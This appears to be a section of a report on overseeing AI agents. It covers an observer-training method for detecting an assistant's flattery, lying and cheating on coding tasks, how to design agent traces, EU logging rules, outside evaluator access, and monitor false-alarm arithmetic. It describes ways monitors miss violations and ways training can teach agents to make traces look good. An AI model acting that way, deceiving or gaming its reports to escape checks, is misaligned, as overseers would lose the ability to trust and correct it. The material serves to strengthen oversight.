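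*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tests a method that gives a language model a second role, the *observer*, which answers questions about how the model behaves in its usual role as an assistant. In the first stage of training, the observer predicts facts about the assistant's next response or explains a response shaped by hidden instructions, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. The researchers check the answers against the assistant's actual behaviour or the hidden instructions. The second stage rewards accurate predictions, including predictions of how the assistant would respond to a changed prompt.

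The researchers then tested whether the observer could detect misbehaviour such as flattery, lying and cheating on coding tasks. Each method's score is the chance that it rates a random example of misbehaviour as more suspicious than a random innocent example, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer sharing the assistant's weights | 0.907 |
| Assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
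| Separate model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Model reading the assistant's internal activations | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Two other models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The paper attributes much of the observer's advantage to sharing the assistant's weights, because the other two models had the same training data and did much worse. That comparison probably exaggerates the advantage, since a separate model without this training scored 0.828. The test of cheating on coding tasks also had only 40 examples. When both reasoned before answering, the observer's average score was 0.823, roughly the same as a separate model's.

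These results are encouraging for catching known kinds of misbehaviour, but they don't solve the problem of the vault. The researchers could check the answer to every training question, so the experiment doesn't show what the observer would report when nobody can check. The observer also isn't independent of the assistant, because they share weights and a change in one may affect the other. Still, after the observer's training, every other method in the comparison also got better on average at detecting the assistant's misbehaviour.

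### What a trace should record

A *trace* is a record of an agent's observations, reasoning and actions that an overseer can read afterwards. To design one, an overseer can think of a violation of each requirement that would look like compliance, and record whatever distinguishes the two.

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) call success and compliance verifiable only if someone can check them with evidence from outside the model's own account. The table applies this standard to software agents.

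| What the overseer wants to know | What to record | What should write the record |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent ignore a warning, or never receive it? | The exact text sent to the model at each step | The harness |
| Did it run the tests it reports? | Commands and their full output | The sandbox |
| Did it look up the answer? | Pages requested and returned | The network connection |
| Did it change anything else? | Files and accounts before and after | The environment |
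| Did a person knowingly approve the action? | The approval, and what was on the person's screen | The approval tool |

For observation design, the most important thing for an overseer to check is what the agent saw. If a tool's output contained a warning but the harness cut it from the history, the agent never saw the warning, and retraining it to heed warnings won't help. If the trace stores only the tool's output, the overseer can't tell whether this happened or the agent read the warning and ignored it.

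How easily an overseer can check an action also depends on its form. A request such as "delete file X" names the operation and its target, but an overseer can tell little from a click at a screen position without the screenshot. Zhu and Cai point out that a narrow coding agent, with tests and a record of its changes, may be easier to verify than a stronger model that works through screenshots.

The trace should also include the agent's reasoning, labeled as the agent's own account. If developers use any part of the trace in the reward, training may teach the agent to make that part look good, so they should keep some records out of training altogether.

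### Logging duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to control critical infrastructure, to build in automatic logging. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for an appropriate period, normally at least six months. These requirements were due to start in August 2026 for most such systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

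For most systems, the Act specifies the purpose of the logs but not their exact contents. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match and the identities of the people who verified the result.

Such a log lets an overseer investigate false matches, but it need not include the input data from searches that found no match. An overseer with only the minimum record therefore can't check whether the system missed someone who was in the database. Lawmakers may have wanted this, since the missing data would mostly be images of people nobody was looking for.

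Many of the software agents in this literature fall outside these rules. Being able to run commands and edit files doesn't by itself make a coding agent high-risk, so its developer or customer usually decides what to record.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Logs help outsiders check an agent only if those outsiders can read them, and some AI companies have begun to let outside organisations examine their evidence. Redwood Research notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI that is meant to lead towards "embedded evaluations".

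An evaluator who can read a company's internal records can check its published claims against them, much as an overseer can check an agent's account against a sandbox log. How much this helps depends on the terms of the evaluation. A narrow scope may exclude the record that would expose a problem, and a company that can delay the evaluator's report may release the model before the report comes out.

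Any redactions the company makes to the report affect the public more than the evaluator. A reader can't tell from a blacked-out paragraph whether it contained a trade secret or evidence of danger. The evaluator could help by stating, in a part the company can't redact, whether the missing material would change the conclusion.

An outside review can depend heavily on a confidential fact. When Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's grading accident, it wanted to know whether the affected training was extensive enough to damage the model's reasoning, but the amount of training was commercially sensitive. Redwood judged the evidence reasonable for readers who trust OpenAI to have resolved the open questions honestly, and "absolutely not convincing" for readers who assume the company reported selectively. Early access still helped, because OpenAI answered Redwood's most important questions before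 publishing.

### Too much to keep and too much to read

A complete trace may contain passwords, medical details and messages from people who never agreed to be recorded. Removing this material protects their privacy but can also remove evidence the overseer needs. One compromise is to replace each name with the same code wherever it appears. An overseer could then check whether the agent sent one customer's records to another without learning who either customer is. Strictly limiting who can read the full trace and setting a date for deleting it also reduce the privacy risk.

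Cost creates a similar trade-off. Tool outputs make up most of a coding agent's trace, so dropping them would save a lot of space. But if the agent then emailed a password to a stranger, the overseer couldn't tell whether the agent had followed an instruction on a web page or acted without one. Storing text is usually cheap compared with having a second model read it, so a company could keep everything for a short time and examine only part of it.

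Human attention is even scarcer. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day, 100 of which contain a serious violation. A monitor that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs would flag about 10,090 runs, of which only 90 contain a violation. Reviewers who can read 200 flagged runs a day would find about two violations.

A second source of evidence can reduce the flagged runs to a number that the reviewers could read in full. If checking the runs against an independent log removed 99% of the false alarms and kept 80 of the real violations, about 180 runs would remain. A second monitor that read the same trace and made the same mistakes would leave the list almost unchanged.

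Reviewers also need to read some unflagged runs, because flagged runs don't show what the monitor misses. When violations are rare, reviewers have to read many of them. If they read 200 random unflagged runs and find no violations, they can be 95% confident only that the violation rate among unflagged runs is below about 1.5%. In this example, the actual rate is about one in 100,000.
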